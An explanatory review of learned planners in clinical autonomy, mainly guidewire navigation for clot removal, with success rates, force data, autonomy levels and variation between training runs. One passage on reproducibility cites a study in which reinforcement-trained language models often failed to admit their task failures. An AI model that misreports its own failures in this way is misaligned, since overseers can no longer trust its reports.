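# Reliability and worst-case performance of learned planners in clinical autonomy

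## What is a learned planner, and what does it do in medicine?

A learned planner is a computer program that chooses the next action of a robot or medical device, using a rule it learned from recorded examples or by trial and error. Engineers call this rule a policy, and it determines what the device does next based on what it measures. Researchers have built learned planners to steer instruments through blood vessels and to carry out steps of surgery. Automatic drug delivery poses the same problem, except that the planner chooses a dose instead of a movement. Because no one writes the rule in advance, engineers can't check it by reading it and have to test the planner to find out how well it works and how badly it can fail.

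### Steering a guidewire

Physicians reach many sites in the brain by pushing a guidewire (a thin flexible wire) and a catheter (a tube that slides over the wire) through an artery or vein. They watch both on fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray image. Robots already help with this, and Jianu (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions*, describes their usual design as leader-follower. The physician works a joystick or similar device, the robot follows, and the physician keeps full control.

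A learned planner steers a medical robot in place of a person using a joystick. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained planners to navigate from the right internal jugular vein in the neck to the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain, where a stent carrying electrodes can pick up signals from the motor cortex.

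The planner works in a loop that runs seven or eight times a second in simulation. At each step it receives an observation: the positions on the X-ray image of three points near the tip of the guidewire, the positions of the same points one step earlier, the position of the target, and the planner's own last command. It does not receive the image itself or a map of the vessels. Because three points reveal little about the vessel around them, the planner is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It outputs an action, four numbers between −1 and 1 that set how fast the guidewire and the catheter each advance or withdraw (up to 40 mm per second) and turn (up to 180 degrees per second). The instruments move, a tracking program reads off the new positions, and the loop starts again. *Autonomous Guidewire Navigation for Robot-assisted Endovascular Interventions*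 (2024) uses much the same loop, with a cap on how far the wire may move and turn in one step that applies regardless of what the planner has learned.

Training also needs a measure of outcome. After each step Robertshaw and colleagues computed a reward:

reward = 0.001 × (millimetres of progress towards the target) − 0.00015, plus 1 if the tip has reached the target

Progress means distance along the centreline of the vessel, and the small constant penalises delay. On the longer of the route's two stretches, about 225 mm, covering the full distance earns roughly 0.22 and arriving earns 1. The formula has no term for how hard the wire presses on the vessel wall, so a planner trained on it will learn to press lightly only as far as that helps the wire arrive.

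An episode is one attempt, from start to finish. In the simulated tests, an episode counted as a success if the tip entered a region around the target as wide as the vessel there, and as a failure if it had not done so after 450 steps, about a minute. The physical robot was slower and had five minutes. Robertshaw and colleagues point out that this rule leaves out contact force, perforation and other injuries, so an episode could count as a success even if the wire scraped the vessel wall on its way to the target.

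### How a planner gets its behaviour

The researchers trained the jugular planners with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Training took 20 million steps, or about a month of non-stop steering at the simulator's pace. Nobody could do that in patients, so all the training took place in a simulator, with friction and stiffness tuned to resemble the real devices. Any error in the simulator's friction carries over into what the planner learns.

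Imitation learning trains a planner to copy a person, so no one has to design a reward. In *Towards Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning*, Barnes, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 647 demonstrations in which an experimenter steered a soft robotic tip through enlarged, 3D-printed vessel mazes to a model aneurysm (a bulge in a vessel wall). They then trained a network to reproduce the experimenter's commands. A small error takes the tip somewhere the experimenter never went, where the network has no example to copy, and the next error tends to be larger. To address this, the team made 429 of the demonstrations recoveries. Some began with the robot already in the wrong branch or past the target. For the others, the team ran an unfinished planner until it failed and recorded a person correcting it. On mazes built from unfamiliar parts, the full planner succeeded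 in 15 of 18 trials, compared with 4 of 18 for a version trained without recoveries.

The two methods can be combined. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward from demonstrations and then practises to maximise it. *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* (2024) applied this to removing clots from brain arteries, but a reward shaped by the researchers did better than the inferred one.

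A world model is a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and a candidate action. The planner can use it to try out several sequences of actions before committing to one, or to practise at length. This reduces the experience needed in the real device or the slow simulator, but a sequence can look good merely because the model's predictions are wrong.

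A conventional controller differs from all of these because an engineer derives its behaviour from a written model of the device and its surroundings. A centreline follower, for instance, measures how far the tip has strayed from the middle of the vessel and steers to reduce that distance. If the model is accurate, the engineer can often calculate the furthest the tip will stray. Models of catheters are often inaccurate, because a push outside the body has no consistent effect on a flexible tip several bends away. Barnes and colleagues also note that model-based methods become computationally demanding in complex anatomy, and that centreline and wall followers need either an accurate reconstruction of the vessels or a camera on the robot. These limitations are the argument for learned planners, but nobody can determine a comparable limit on the tip's error by inspecting the 95 million parameters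 of Barnes and colleagues' network.

### Counting successes

A training run is one complete training of a planner from one random starting point, and its seed is the number that fixes the random choices. In a non-medical example, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained planners for a low-cost robot arm on identical demonstrations with several seeds, so the runs differed only in things such as initial weights, the order of the examples and random noise.

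The first figure people report for a planner is its success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, polled 22 experts on how to test clot-removal robots, and everyone who rated success rate thought it important. A rate from few attempts is a rough estimate, and a confidence interval shows how rough. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. The jugular planners succeeded in 14 of 20 physical runs, or 70%, with an interval from 48.1% to 85.5%. Each condition had 5 runs, and for 4 successes in 5 the same formula (Wilson's) gives an interval from about 38% to 96%.

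Such an interval covers random variation among episodes like those in the test, but not the effect of a different seed or of a patient whose vessels branch differently. To check how a planner handles different vessels, developers use a hold-out anatomy, which they reserve for testing.

Tests take place in four settings: *in silico* (simulation), *in vitro* (a physical model such as a printed vessel), *ex vivo* (tissue outside a living body, in which the clot-removal panel included human cadavers) and *in vivo* (a living body, typically a pig before any patient). Researchers can measure the force on the vessel wall in a simulation without disturbing anything, or with sensors under or on a printed vessel, but Robertshaw and colleagues know of no meaningful way to measure it in patients. The panel lists perforation and haemorrhage as outcomes only for *in vivo* tests. So there is still no agreed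 figure for how much force is too much. The position statement makes it an early priority to connect forces in a model with complications in a body. Until someone does, a low force reading in a plastic vessel is weak evidence of safety.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A developer who calls a planner reliable may mean that training it again with a new seed would produce one about as good. This is a claim about the training method, that its results vary little from run to run. She may instead mean that this particular planner, now frozen, performs much the same from one episode to the next, or that its worst episodes are not very bad.

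Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave each of these a number. For spread, whether between training runs or between episodes of a fixed policy, they used the interquartile range: the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the worst outcomes they used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

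Here X is performance, E is the average, and VaR_α(X) is the level that the worst fraction α of cases fall at or below. With α at 1%, CVaR is the average performance in the worst hundredth of cases. If X measures harm instead, CVaR is the average over the highest hundredth. Over a set of training runs, the same formula gives the average performance of the worst planners. Researchers outside medicine still use these measures, as in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

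A hypothetical example shows why one number cannot measure all three. Two planners each run 1,000 episodes and fail 20 times. The first always fails by stopping short, which has a harm of 1 on some scale. The second stops short ten times and perforates a vessel ten times, and each perforation has a harm of 100. Both have a success rate of 98%, and both have an interquartile range of harm of zero because that measure discards the top and bottom quarters. The CVaR at 1% is 1 for the first planner and 100 for the second.

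A confidence interval around the average does not measure spread either, though papers often present it as if it did. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) explain in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the standard error of a mean shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, while the spread does not shrink. Training a hundred more planners would make the estimate of the average very precise, but the planners would still differ from each other as much as before.

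The first two meanings are also hard to tell apart in a small experiment. When Cowling tested the same trained planner twice on the same ten object placements, the two scores differed by 2 successes on average. So if two seeds score 6 and 8 out of 10, the planners may differ, or the gap may be only variation between tests. Cowling could separate the two only because he tested single planners repeatedly and also tested several seeds.

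### What can go wrong

The mildest failure is failing to reach the target. In the jugular experiment, the wire lodged in small side branches or stuck at the base of the sinus, with a great deal of friction. A device can also reach the wrong place, as in one physical run where it entered the left jugular vein instead of the sinus. The surgical equivalent is cutting or clipping the wrong structure. A success count treats both kinds of failure equally.

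A planner's success rate can miss excessive force entirely. Robertshaw and colleagues report that when people remove clots by hand, about 1% of procedures perforate a vessel, 2% tear its lining, and 9% send fragments of clot further downstream. A planner could cause any of these complications and still be recorded as successful. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) therefore recorded the force at the instrument tip alongside the success rate and included force in the reward.

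A wrong dose can go unnoticed in the same way. This is the central danger in insulin delivery, but it also exists in navigation. Vessels show on X-ray for only a few seconds after an injection of contrast dye, which is toxic, and Barnes and colleagues let their planner choose when to inject it. A planner that injects too often may well reach the target more easily.

Another problem is late handover, where the planner gets into difficulty and the clinician takes over too late to help. Robertshaw and colleagues built a separate program to predict failures, and in simulation its first warning came a median of 2.9 to 3.6 seconds before the failure, depending on the task and anatomy. Whether that is enough time depends on what the clinician is doing when the warning comes, which depends on how much of the work the device leaves to her.

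### Who is in control

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy that most later authors have adopted or adapted.

| Level | What the robot does | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the operator's commands, including remote ones | The operator, who commands every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the hand mechanically | The operator, who has continuous control |
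| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task that a human starts, such as a row of stitches where the surgeon indicated | The surgeon, who monitors and steps in as needed |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries one out without close oversight | A human, chiefly beforehand, by choosing or approving the strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | A supervising doctor, like a senior surgeon over a trainee |
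| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nobody needs to |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, refined the scheme by asking who generates, selects, executes and monitors each action. In their version, a Level 4 robot may ask the surgeon to take over when it is too uncertain, but it must be able to finish the task if she doesn't take over. Even at Level 5, the surgeon can still step in. Of the 49 robots they found cleared in the United States by the end of 2023, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

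Papers assign autonomy levels inconsistently. Yang and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone to an approved plan at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 4. A guidewire planner is also hard to classify. The physician picks the target, the machine goes there and the physician watches, which is Level 2 by the 2017 definition. But Lee and colleagues describe Level 2 actions as preprogrammed and predictable, and a learned planner's movements are neither. If the planner also chooses when to inject dye, it is arguably making a small medical decision, and Yang and colleagues reserve medical decisions for Level 4.

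## How well have learned planners done on clinical tasks?

In simulated arteries, the best learned planners now reach their target in at least 90% of attempts. In printed arteries, average success rates range from about a third to three quarters, and no planner has fully managed the turn from the aorta up the left carotid artery. The evidence on clot removal discussed here comes from one group at King's College London. Its five studies between March 2025 and August 2026 use the same simulator and many of the same patient scans, so they don't confirm one another as independent trials would. The surgical evidence is more limited, coming from eight pig gallbladders and four live rabbits.

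Mechanical thrombectomy is the removal of a clot from a brain artery. The physician first pushes a guidewire and a catheter from the groin up the aorta, steers them into the left or right common carotid artery at the arch above the heart, and continues into the internal carotid artery in the neck. Thinner instruments then pass through the catheter to the clot.

### Simulated arteries

The March 2025 study, *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, covered the last part of this route, from the internal carotid to the middle cerebral artery, where clots often lodge. The researchers built simulated arteries from scans of 12 patients, using ten for training and two for testing. Over 80 test episodes, the best planner succeeded 96% of the time, took 7.0 seconds on average and pressed on the vessel wall with a mean tip force of 0.24 newtons (N).

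That planner's reward combined progress and arrival with a reward inferred from demonstrations and a penalty on force. The penalty applied only when the tip force F rose above 0.85 N, slightly more than anything in the demonstrations:

penalty = 0.01 × (F − 0.85)

At 1.0 N, the upper limit of the forces in the tests, the penalty comes to 0.0015 per step. Each step already reduced the reward by 0.005, so an extra step reduced it more than a hard push did. Mean force still fell when the group added the penalty, from 0.27 to 0.24 N with the inferred reward and from 0.29 to 0.24 N without it. Success rose from 88% to 96% with the inferred reward but fell from 93% to 78% without it. The study gives results for only one planner per reward, so readers can't tell how much of either change came from the penalty and how much from chance variation between training runs.

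All forces stayed below 1.5 N, the vessel rupture threshold proposed in earlier work. But the simulated vessel walls were rigid, so perforation could not occur in these tests.

The 96% also calls for caution because it comes from only two patients, both with fairly straight arteries. Tortuosity, the length of an artery divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, ranged from 1.11 to 1.21 in their internal carotids, compared with an average of about 1.29 in the training patients. Their middle cerebral arteries were narrower than average, though, which may have made the end of the route harder. The group also tested each planner every 250,000 training steps and reported the version that scored highest, which favors lucky test sessions as well as good planners. If those tests ran on the two reserved patients, as the description suggests, the group used the same patients to choose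 the version and to evaluate it.

*World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Granados and colleagues, 2025) covered the longer approach from the groin. It divided the route into five stretches: one up to the top of the descending aorta, two from there into the left and right common carotids, and two on into the internal carotid on each side. A single planner had to learn all five. The study compared the training methods Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which has no model of how the instruments move, and TD-MPC2, which plans each step with a world model.

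Each of the two generalist planners made 250 attempts in the ten anatomies on which it had trained. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 65% and SAC in 37%. TD-MPC2's success rate ranged from 96% on the way up the aorta to 22% at the turn into the left common carotid. SAC was also a weak baseline. The group had earlier trained five specialist SAC planners on one stretch each, and these scored between 82% and 100%. Neither generalist matched the specialist on any stretch.

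TD-MPC2 was slower than SAC, averaging 15.2 seconds against 8.2. These studies count time only for successful attempts, and SAC succeeded mostly on the easy stretch up the aorta, so the two averages cover different mixes of routes. On that stretch alone, where both methods succeeded in 96% of attempts, TD-MPC2 still took nearly twice as long.

### Right and left in a printed model

If specialdist planners do better than generalists, an obvious design is to keep the specialists and switch between them. Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*. Their method, hierarchical modular multi-agent reinforcement learning, trains one planner for each stretch of the route and uses a fixed rule to choose among the planners' proposed actions based on the positions of the device and the target. In simulation, on a single anatomy,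 it completed the whole route from the groin to the internal carotid in 100% of episodes on the right and 84% on the left. A single SAC planner trained on the whole route never completed it on either side.

The group then printed an anatomy in clear resin and had a robot steer real instruments through it, with an overhead camera in place of X-ray. They tested two versions of the planner, one trained on a single anatomy and one trained on ten. Both had been trained on the printed anatomy. Each version made ten attempts at each of four tasks. The table compares the results of the version trained on ten anatomies with its results in simulation on the same anatomy.

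| Task | Right, simulated | Right, printed | Left, simulated | Left, printed | Printed, both sides averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groin to common carotid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Aorta to internal carotid | 100% | 80% | 76% | 0% | 40% |

The other version did much the same, with 100% and 70% on the right and nothing on the left.

On the first task, this planner always worked on the right and never on the left, for an average of 50%. A planner that works half the time in every patient would have the same average, but a hospital could at least consider using this one for right-sided clots and bar it from left-sided ones. The average also depends on how many left-sided attempts the experimenters scheduled. If three quarters of the attempts had been on the right, the same planner would have scored 75%.

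The paper's abstract averages the left and right sides for the simulated results too. It gives 56% to 80% for the planner trained on ten anatomies, while the separate results for each side range from 46% (left, whole route) to 98% (right, as far as the common carotid).

The choice of catheter partly explains the planners' zero success rate on the left side. The left carotid leaves the aortic arch at a sharp angle, and clinicians normally enter it with a catheter that has a bent or hooked tip. The group used a straight one and called the left side a "superhuman" task. An interventional neuroradiologist with ten years as a consultant, working in the same model, succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts on the right and 2 of 10 on the left. But the simulated catheter was also straight, and the planners succeeded in 76% to 100% of left-sided attempts in simulation. The group suggests that the friction and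 the properties of the real devices differed from the simulated ones, but whatever the cause, nobody could have predicted the zero from the simulated scores.

The two versions failed a combined 40 times on the left, in attempts that could last up to 11 minutes. The group did not measure how hard the instruments pressed on the wall in these or any other attempts in the printed model.

### Anatomies kept out of training

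In April 2026, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues tested the world model, TD-MPC2, on unfamiliar anatomies in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*. They trained on ten anatomies and held out five for testing. Across 250 simulated attempts each, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 58% and SAC in 36%. TD-MPC2's drop from 65% on familiar anatomies looks modest.

TD-MPC2's lead over SAC looks less modest given how the group built the anatomies. Each joins a different patient's aortic arch, neck and head arteries to a rescaled copy of one patient's torso, which all the anatomies share. The stretch up the aorta was therefore never really new, and both methods scored 94% on it. Over the other four stretches, TD-MPC2 averaged about 49% and SAC about 22%.

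TD-MPC2 also pressed slightly harder, with a mean tip force of 0.15 N against 0.13 N and a peak of 0.55 N against 0.50 N. Its reward contained no force term. Robertshaw and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, given the higher success rate, because the mean is a tenth of the proposed rupture threshold of 1.5 N. However, a vessel tears at the moment of greatest force, so the threshold should be compared with the peak rather than the mean. The paper gives peak force as an average over all episodes, so a few episodes could have peaked well above 0.55 N. It describes all the recorded values as well below 1.5 N but doesn't give the highest.

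The physical tests took place under X-ray in a mock operating room, in a printed copy of one training anatomy, with five attempts per stretch. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts and SAC in 15 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Successful attempts took 111 seconds with TD-MPC2 and 66 with SAC. The group considers such a delay negligible compared with the hours a patient may spend being moved between hospitals, which seems fair. Both methods failed all five attempts at the left common carotid. On the next stretch up the left side, SAC succeeded in 5 of 5, compared with 16% in simulation on the hold-out anatomies. Simulation can underestimate physical performance as well as overestimate it, at least when the anatomies differ.

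The most useful part of the study for anyone interested in rare harm is its list of what went wrong in the printed model:

| Failure | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 3 | 4 |
| Entered the wrong branch | 4 | 1 |
| Entered the left carotid but got no further | 0 | 2 |
| Left the model where the ascending aorta begins | 2 | 1 |
| Coiled and did not recover | 1 | 0 |

In three runs, the device left the model at the ascending aorta. This vessel begins at the heart, so in a patient the device would have moved towards the aortic valve.

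In August 2026, Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues revisited the gap between specialists and generalists in *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation*. They first trained a separate planner for each combination of stretch and anatomy, which made 150 planners across five stretches and 30 training anatomies. They then trained a specialist for each stretch on the pooled recorded experience of that stretch's 30 planners. Finally, they trained one generalist on the pooled experience of the five specialists.

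The generalist is again a TD-MPC2 planner. At each step it draws many candidate sequences of actions and scores each one with its world model:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards of the next three steps, Q estimates all the reward after that, and γ discounts later rewards. The planner keeps the best sequences, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. It then carries out only the first action and plans again. Three steps last about 0.4 seconds, so the planner depends heavily on Q. The group tried planning more than three steps ahead whenever the best sequences remained widely scattered. The success rate hardly changed (90% against 89%), although the failed attempts ended closer to the target.

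On the ten anatomies from the earlier work, the new generalist had an average success rate of 74%, compared with 65% for the older TD-MPC2 planner. But on the hardest task, the turn into the left common carotid, its success rate was 8%, compared with 22% for TD-MPC2.

Training on 30 anatomies helped far more. In ten held-out anatomies, the planner averaged 90% success in simulation, with 92% to 100% on four stretches and 60% at the left common carotid. This is the strongest simulated result of the five studies because it rests on the most new patients. Success still varied between patients. In one unseen anatomy, used for a separate experiment, it started at 41% and rose to 83% after about 107 minutes of further training in a simulation of that patient's vessels. The group proposes doing this training during the transfer between hospitals, though the 107 minutes don't include the work of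 turning a scan into a simulation. They also suggest that if the planner keeps failing in the simulated vessels, the clinician could decide to do the whole procedure herself.

In a printed copy of one held-out anatomy, the planner averaged 60% without the extra practice and 67% with it, from five attempts per stretch. These figures are not comparable with those from April because the group had changed the scoring. Each attempt at the left common carotid now counted twice, once for entering the artery and once for reaching the original target further up. Rescoring the April runs this way lowers SAC from 60% to 50% and TD-MPC2 from 68% to 63%. Under the old scoring, the August planner would have averaged 68% without the extra practice and 72% with it.

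The new scoring shows some progress, since the planner got the wire into the left carotid in one of five attempts, and in two of five after practice. But across the three studies with printed models, planners failed in all 65 attempts to steer from the aorta to a target in or beyond the left common carotid. All of these attempts used straight catheters. The August study does not report contact forces in either setting.

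### A comparison with two clinicians

In the clot-removal work, a clinician's only role was to check the printed model. Barnes and colleagues compared their planner with clinicians in their experiment with the soft robotic tip. Two clinicians trained in neurointervention, one with 25 years of experience and one with three, used the same control handle as the person who had recorded the demonstrations. After ten practice runs each, they attempted the same 18 trials as the planner, in the three unfamiliar mazes. The planner and the senior clinician each succeeded in 15 trials, and the junior clinician succeeded in 14.

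The planner matched two expert clinicians, but neither had used the robot before, while all the planner's training was on it. The enlarged mazes were also flat. The result therefore does not show that the planner would match the clinicians using their own instruments in a patient.

The planner moved at 6.3 mm per second, compared with 4.1 and 3.5 for the clinicians, and injected contrast dye every 7.5 seconds, compared with every 22 and 28. Its speed explains part of the difference in injection frequency, but it still used roughly twice as much dye per millimetre travelled. The success rate doesn't account for the extra dye.

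The planner and the clinicians failed in different ways. In all three of the planner's failures the tip stalled, moving less than 2 mm in the last 20 seconds, which does little damage if someone is watching. In all seven of the clinicians' failures the tip was still moving back and forth when the 60 seconds ran out, and they might have succeeded with more time. The choice of network affected both the number and the kind of failures. Barnes and colleagues also trained a different type of network, a diffusion policy, to do the same job, and it failed 14 times out of 18. In nine of those failures the robot buckled against the wall, which in an artery would matter much more than stopping short.

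The team later built a maze from a patient's scan, flattened and enlarged fivefold, and used it to test three ways of describing the target to the network. The best succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and the other two in 8 and 10. A different one might have worked best in a second patient's maze.

### Surgery on tissue and in live animals

A success rate alone is harder to interpret for surgical planners than for guidewire navigation, because cutting the wrong duct can't be undone, whereas a guidewire that enters the wrong branch can usually be withdrawn.

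The best-known result is *SRT-H*, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) published in *Science Robotics*. Their robot performed 17 steps of gallbladder removal, placing clips on the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder and cutting between the clips. It learned from demonstrations, and its planner has two levels. An upper network takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as an instruction to place the next clip, and a lower network turns it into movement. When a movement goes wrong, for example when the gripper misses, the upper network can issue a correction, so the robot often recovers without help.

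The robot completed all the steps on all eight pig gallbladders outside the body without intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon. Eight successes don't rule out a substantial failure rate. The test also left out much of what makes the operation dangerous. Tissue outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not have to free the gallbladder from the liver.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a planner for removing the appendix. The researchers recorded 849 training demonstrations in live animals without a robot, by fixing sensors to the hand-held instruments that surgeons already use. The trained planner completed the operation in three of four live rabbits, with its electrosurgical instrument switched on. It worked under shared autonomy, in which a person and the robot divide the control, so the three successes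 were partly due to the person. Pre-training on tissue outside the body did not change any of the planner's decisions in the live animals. The researchers take this as a reason to record demonstrations in live surgery. It also suggests that such pre-training may be less useful than hoped.

Some reports of robots operating on live animals do not involve a learned planner. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots took part in two gallbladder removals in live pigs, with a surgeon at a console controlling the instruments. The study still shows conditions that a planner would face, since the instruments' entry points kept shifting as the animal breathed and the robot's base drifted slightly. The team placed the clips by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot, so the robots did not perform the steps that Kim and colleagues had automated.

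None of these studies tested a learned planner on a human patient. In August 2026, Robertshaw and colleagues wrote that they knew of no test in a living body of autonomous navigation for clot removal.

The table below counts each anatomy once, however many attempts the researchers made in it. If a study compares several planners, the table shows the one the researchers presented as their best.

| Study | Test setting | Independent anatomies | Success rate | Information on severe failures |
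|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* | *In silico* | 2, unseen | 96% | Tip force 1.0 N or less; rigid walls |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, September 2025 | *In silico* | 10, all used in training | 65% (22–96% by stretch) | None |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, February 2026 | *In silico* | 10, all used in training | 46–98% by task | None |
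| Same study | *In vitro* | 1, not new | 80–100% right, 0% left | None; no force measurements |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, April 2026 | *In silico* | 5, unseen | 58% (38–94% by stretch) | Peak tip force, as an average only |
| Same study | *In vitro* | 1, used in training | 68% | Failure types; one exit at the heart end of the aorta |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, August 2026 | *In silico* | 10, unseen | 90% (60–100% by stretch) | None |
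| Same study | *In vitro* | 1, unseen | 60%, or 67% after extra practice | Examples of wrong branches; no force measurements |
| Barnes and colleagues | *In vitro*, flat and enlarged | 3 unseen mazes | 83% | Failure types; three stalls |
| Kim and colleagues | *Ex vivo*, pig | 8 | 100% | No failed specimen |
| *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* | *In vivo*, rabbit, shared control | 4 | 75% | One operation not completed |

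## Why do identical training runs give different planners?

A planner that learns by trial and error produces its own training data, so a small random difference early on changes what the planner does, and therefore what data it collects and what it learns next. In simulated control tasks, this can cause a large minority of runs to never learn the task, even with identical settings. Planners that learn from a fixed set of recordings tend to vary less, though there are exceptions.

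### How a small difference grows

Two runs that each train a guidewire planner with the reward from the jugular study, which gives 1 for arriving and about 0.22 for covering the full distance, can diverge by chance. Each run starts from a network with random weights, so its first commands are arbitrary, and the training program keeps adding random variation to make the planner try new movements. In one run, the wire might enter the correct branch early and reach the target. Training makes those movements more likely, so the wire arrives more often and much of the new data comes from vessels near the target. In the other run, the wire might keep lodging in a side branch. The planner then never earns the reward for arriving, learns only from the small reward for progress, and may settle on movements that take the wire most of the way but no further.

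Imitation learning doesn't have this loop, because the demonstrations stay the same whatever the planner does. Tanaka and Mahmood provide some evidence that the loop matters. They also trained image-recognition networks, which learn from fixed data, and the middle 90% of those runs never spread over more than 5% of the scale, while planners that learned by trial and error often spread several times as far. But recognising images differs from control in many other ways, and they didn't test whether initial weights, exploration or something else caused the spread.

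Cowling's robot-arm study offers a faint sign that initial weights matter. ACT, one of his four types of planner, started from the same random weights whenever it had the same seed, however many demonstrations it learned from. Across all amounts of data, the ACT planners with seed 0 succeeded in 19 of 50 episodes, while those with each of the other three seeds succeeded in 27 or 28. Cowling noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and doesn't claim it as a finding.

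Runs can diverge even with the same seed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed seed. The researchers changed only how the computer split each batch of examples into smaller pieces. The sums are mathematically identical, but computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different totals. Across six ways of splitting, the rate at which the models admitted a failure ranged from 19% to 85%, while their task success ranged only from 33% to 46%. All five repeats of one split reproduced its result exactly. The models could also diverge late in training. When the researchers restarted from a saved point and changed only the random sampling from then on, the models' reporting behavior still differed.

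Planners run on the same rounded arithmetic as language models. A developer who wants to reproduce a planner should therefore record the software and hardware as well as the seed.

### A hundred runs per task

Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained several methods with fixed settings and changed only the random seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learning curves from different seeds did not overlap, which made comparisons between methods unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that several well-known improvements on Atari video games vanished or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty in the results.

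Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread between runs. They trained planners with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using SAC, which the clot-removal studies also used, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another common method. They scored each run by its average reward per episode over the whole of training, so a run that learned late scored lower than one that learned early.

A statistical test rejected the bell curve for the scores in about 68% of the combinations of task and method, so the mean and standard deviation can describe them poorly. Some distributions had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks. When PPO learned to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed and scored around zero, which was more than one standard deviation below the mean.

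A simplified version of the pendulum result shows how that happens. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs score 800 out of 1,000 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 560, and the usual summaries look like this:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 523 to 597 |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean | 488 to 632 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 193 to 927 |
| Interquartile mean | 720 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 |

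No run scored near 560, and the first two ranges contain no runs because they describe only the precision of the average. The standard deviation measures spread, but its range stops well short of the failures. More generally, if a fraction f of runs score zero and the rest score M, the mean is (1 − f)M and the standard deviation is M√(f(1 − f)). When fewer than half the runs fail, the mean is larger than the standard deviation, so the range stays above zero and misses the failures.

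Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for comparing methods. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging, which makes sense for that purpose because a few odd runs can't decide the result. In this example, though, it discards 25 of the 30 failures.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores:

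spread = 100% × (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

For 48 of the researchers' tasks, the possible scores run from 0 to 1,000. For the other 11, they used the highest and lowest scores from their own experiments as the limits. The spread in the example is 80%. They suggest 5% as a reasonable spread, because that was the largest among their image-recognition networks. Leaving out the extremes prevents one unusual run from distorting the measure, but locating the 5th percentile with any accuracy takes many runs.

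They then compared four methods on the 48 tasks, again with 100 runs each. TD-MPC2 is the world-model method from the clot-removal studies, and TD-MPC is its predecessor. The table shows average scores over the last 100,000 training steps, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Spread between runs | 5th-percentile run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 33% | 21% | 30% |
| SAC | 25% | 26% | 32% |
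| TD-MPC | 11% | 42% | 49% |
| TD-MPC2 | 17% | 39% | 50% |

The spread column covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. A method that fails on every run can still have a small spread, so Tanaka and Mahmood left out the 27 tasks on which at least one method had a 95th-percentile score below 200, meaning that it did badly even in a near-best run. TD-MPC had the smallest spread, but its 95th-percentile score was below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

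TD-MPC2 was more repeatable than SAC, which is mildly encouraging for the King's College London group, but its spread was still more than three times the suggested 5%. Steering a catheter is a different task, so the figures don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason not to treat one trained planner as typical of its method.

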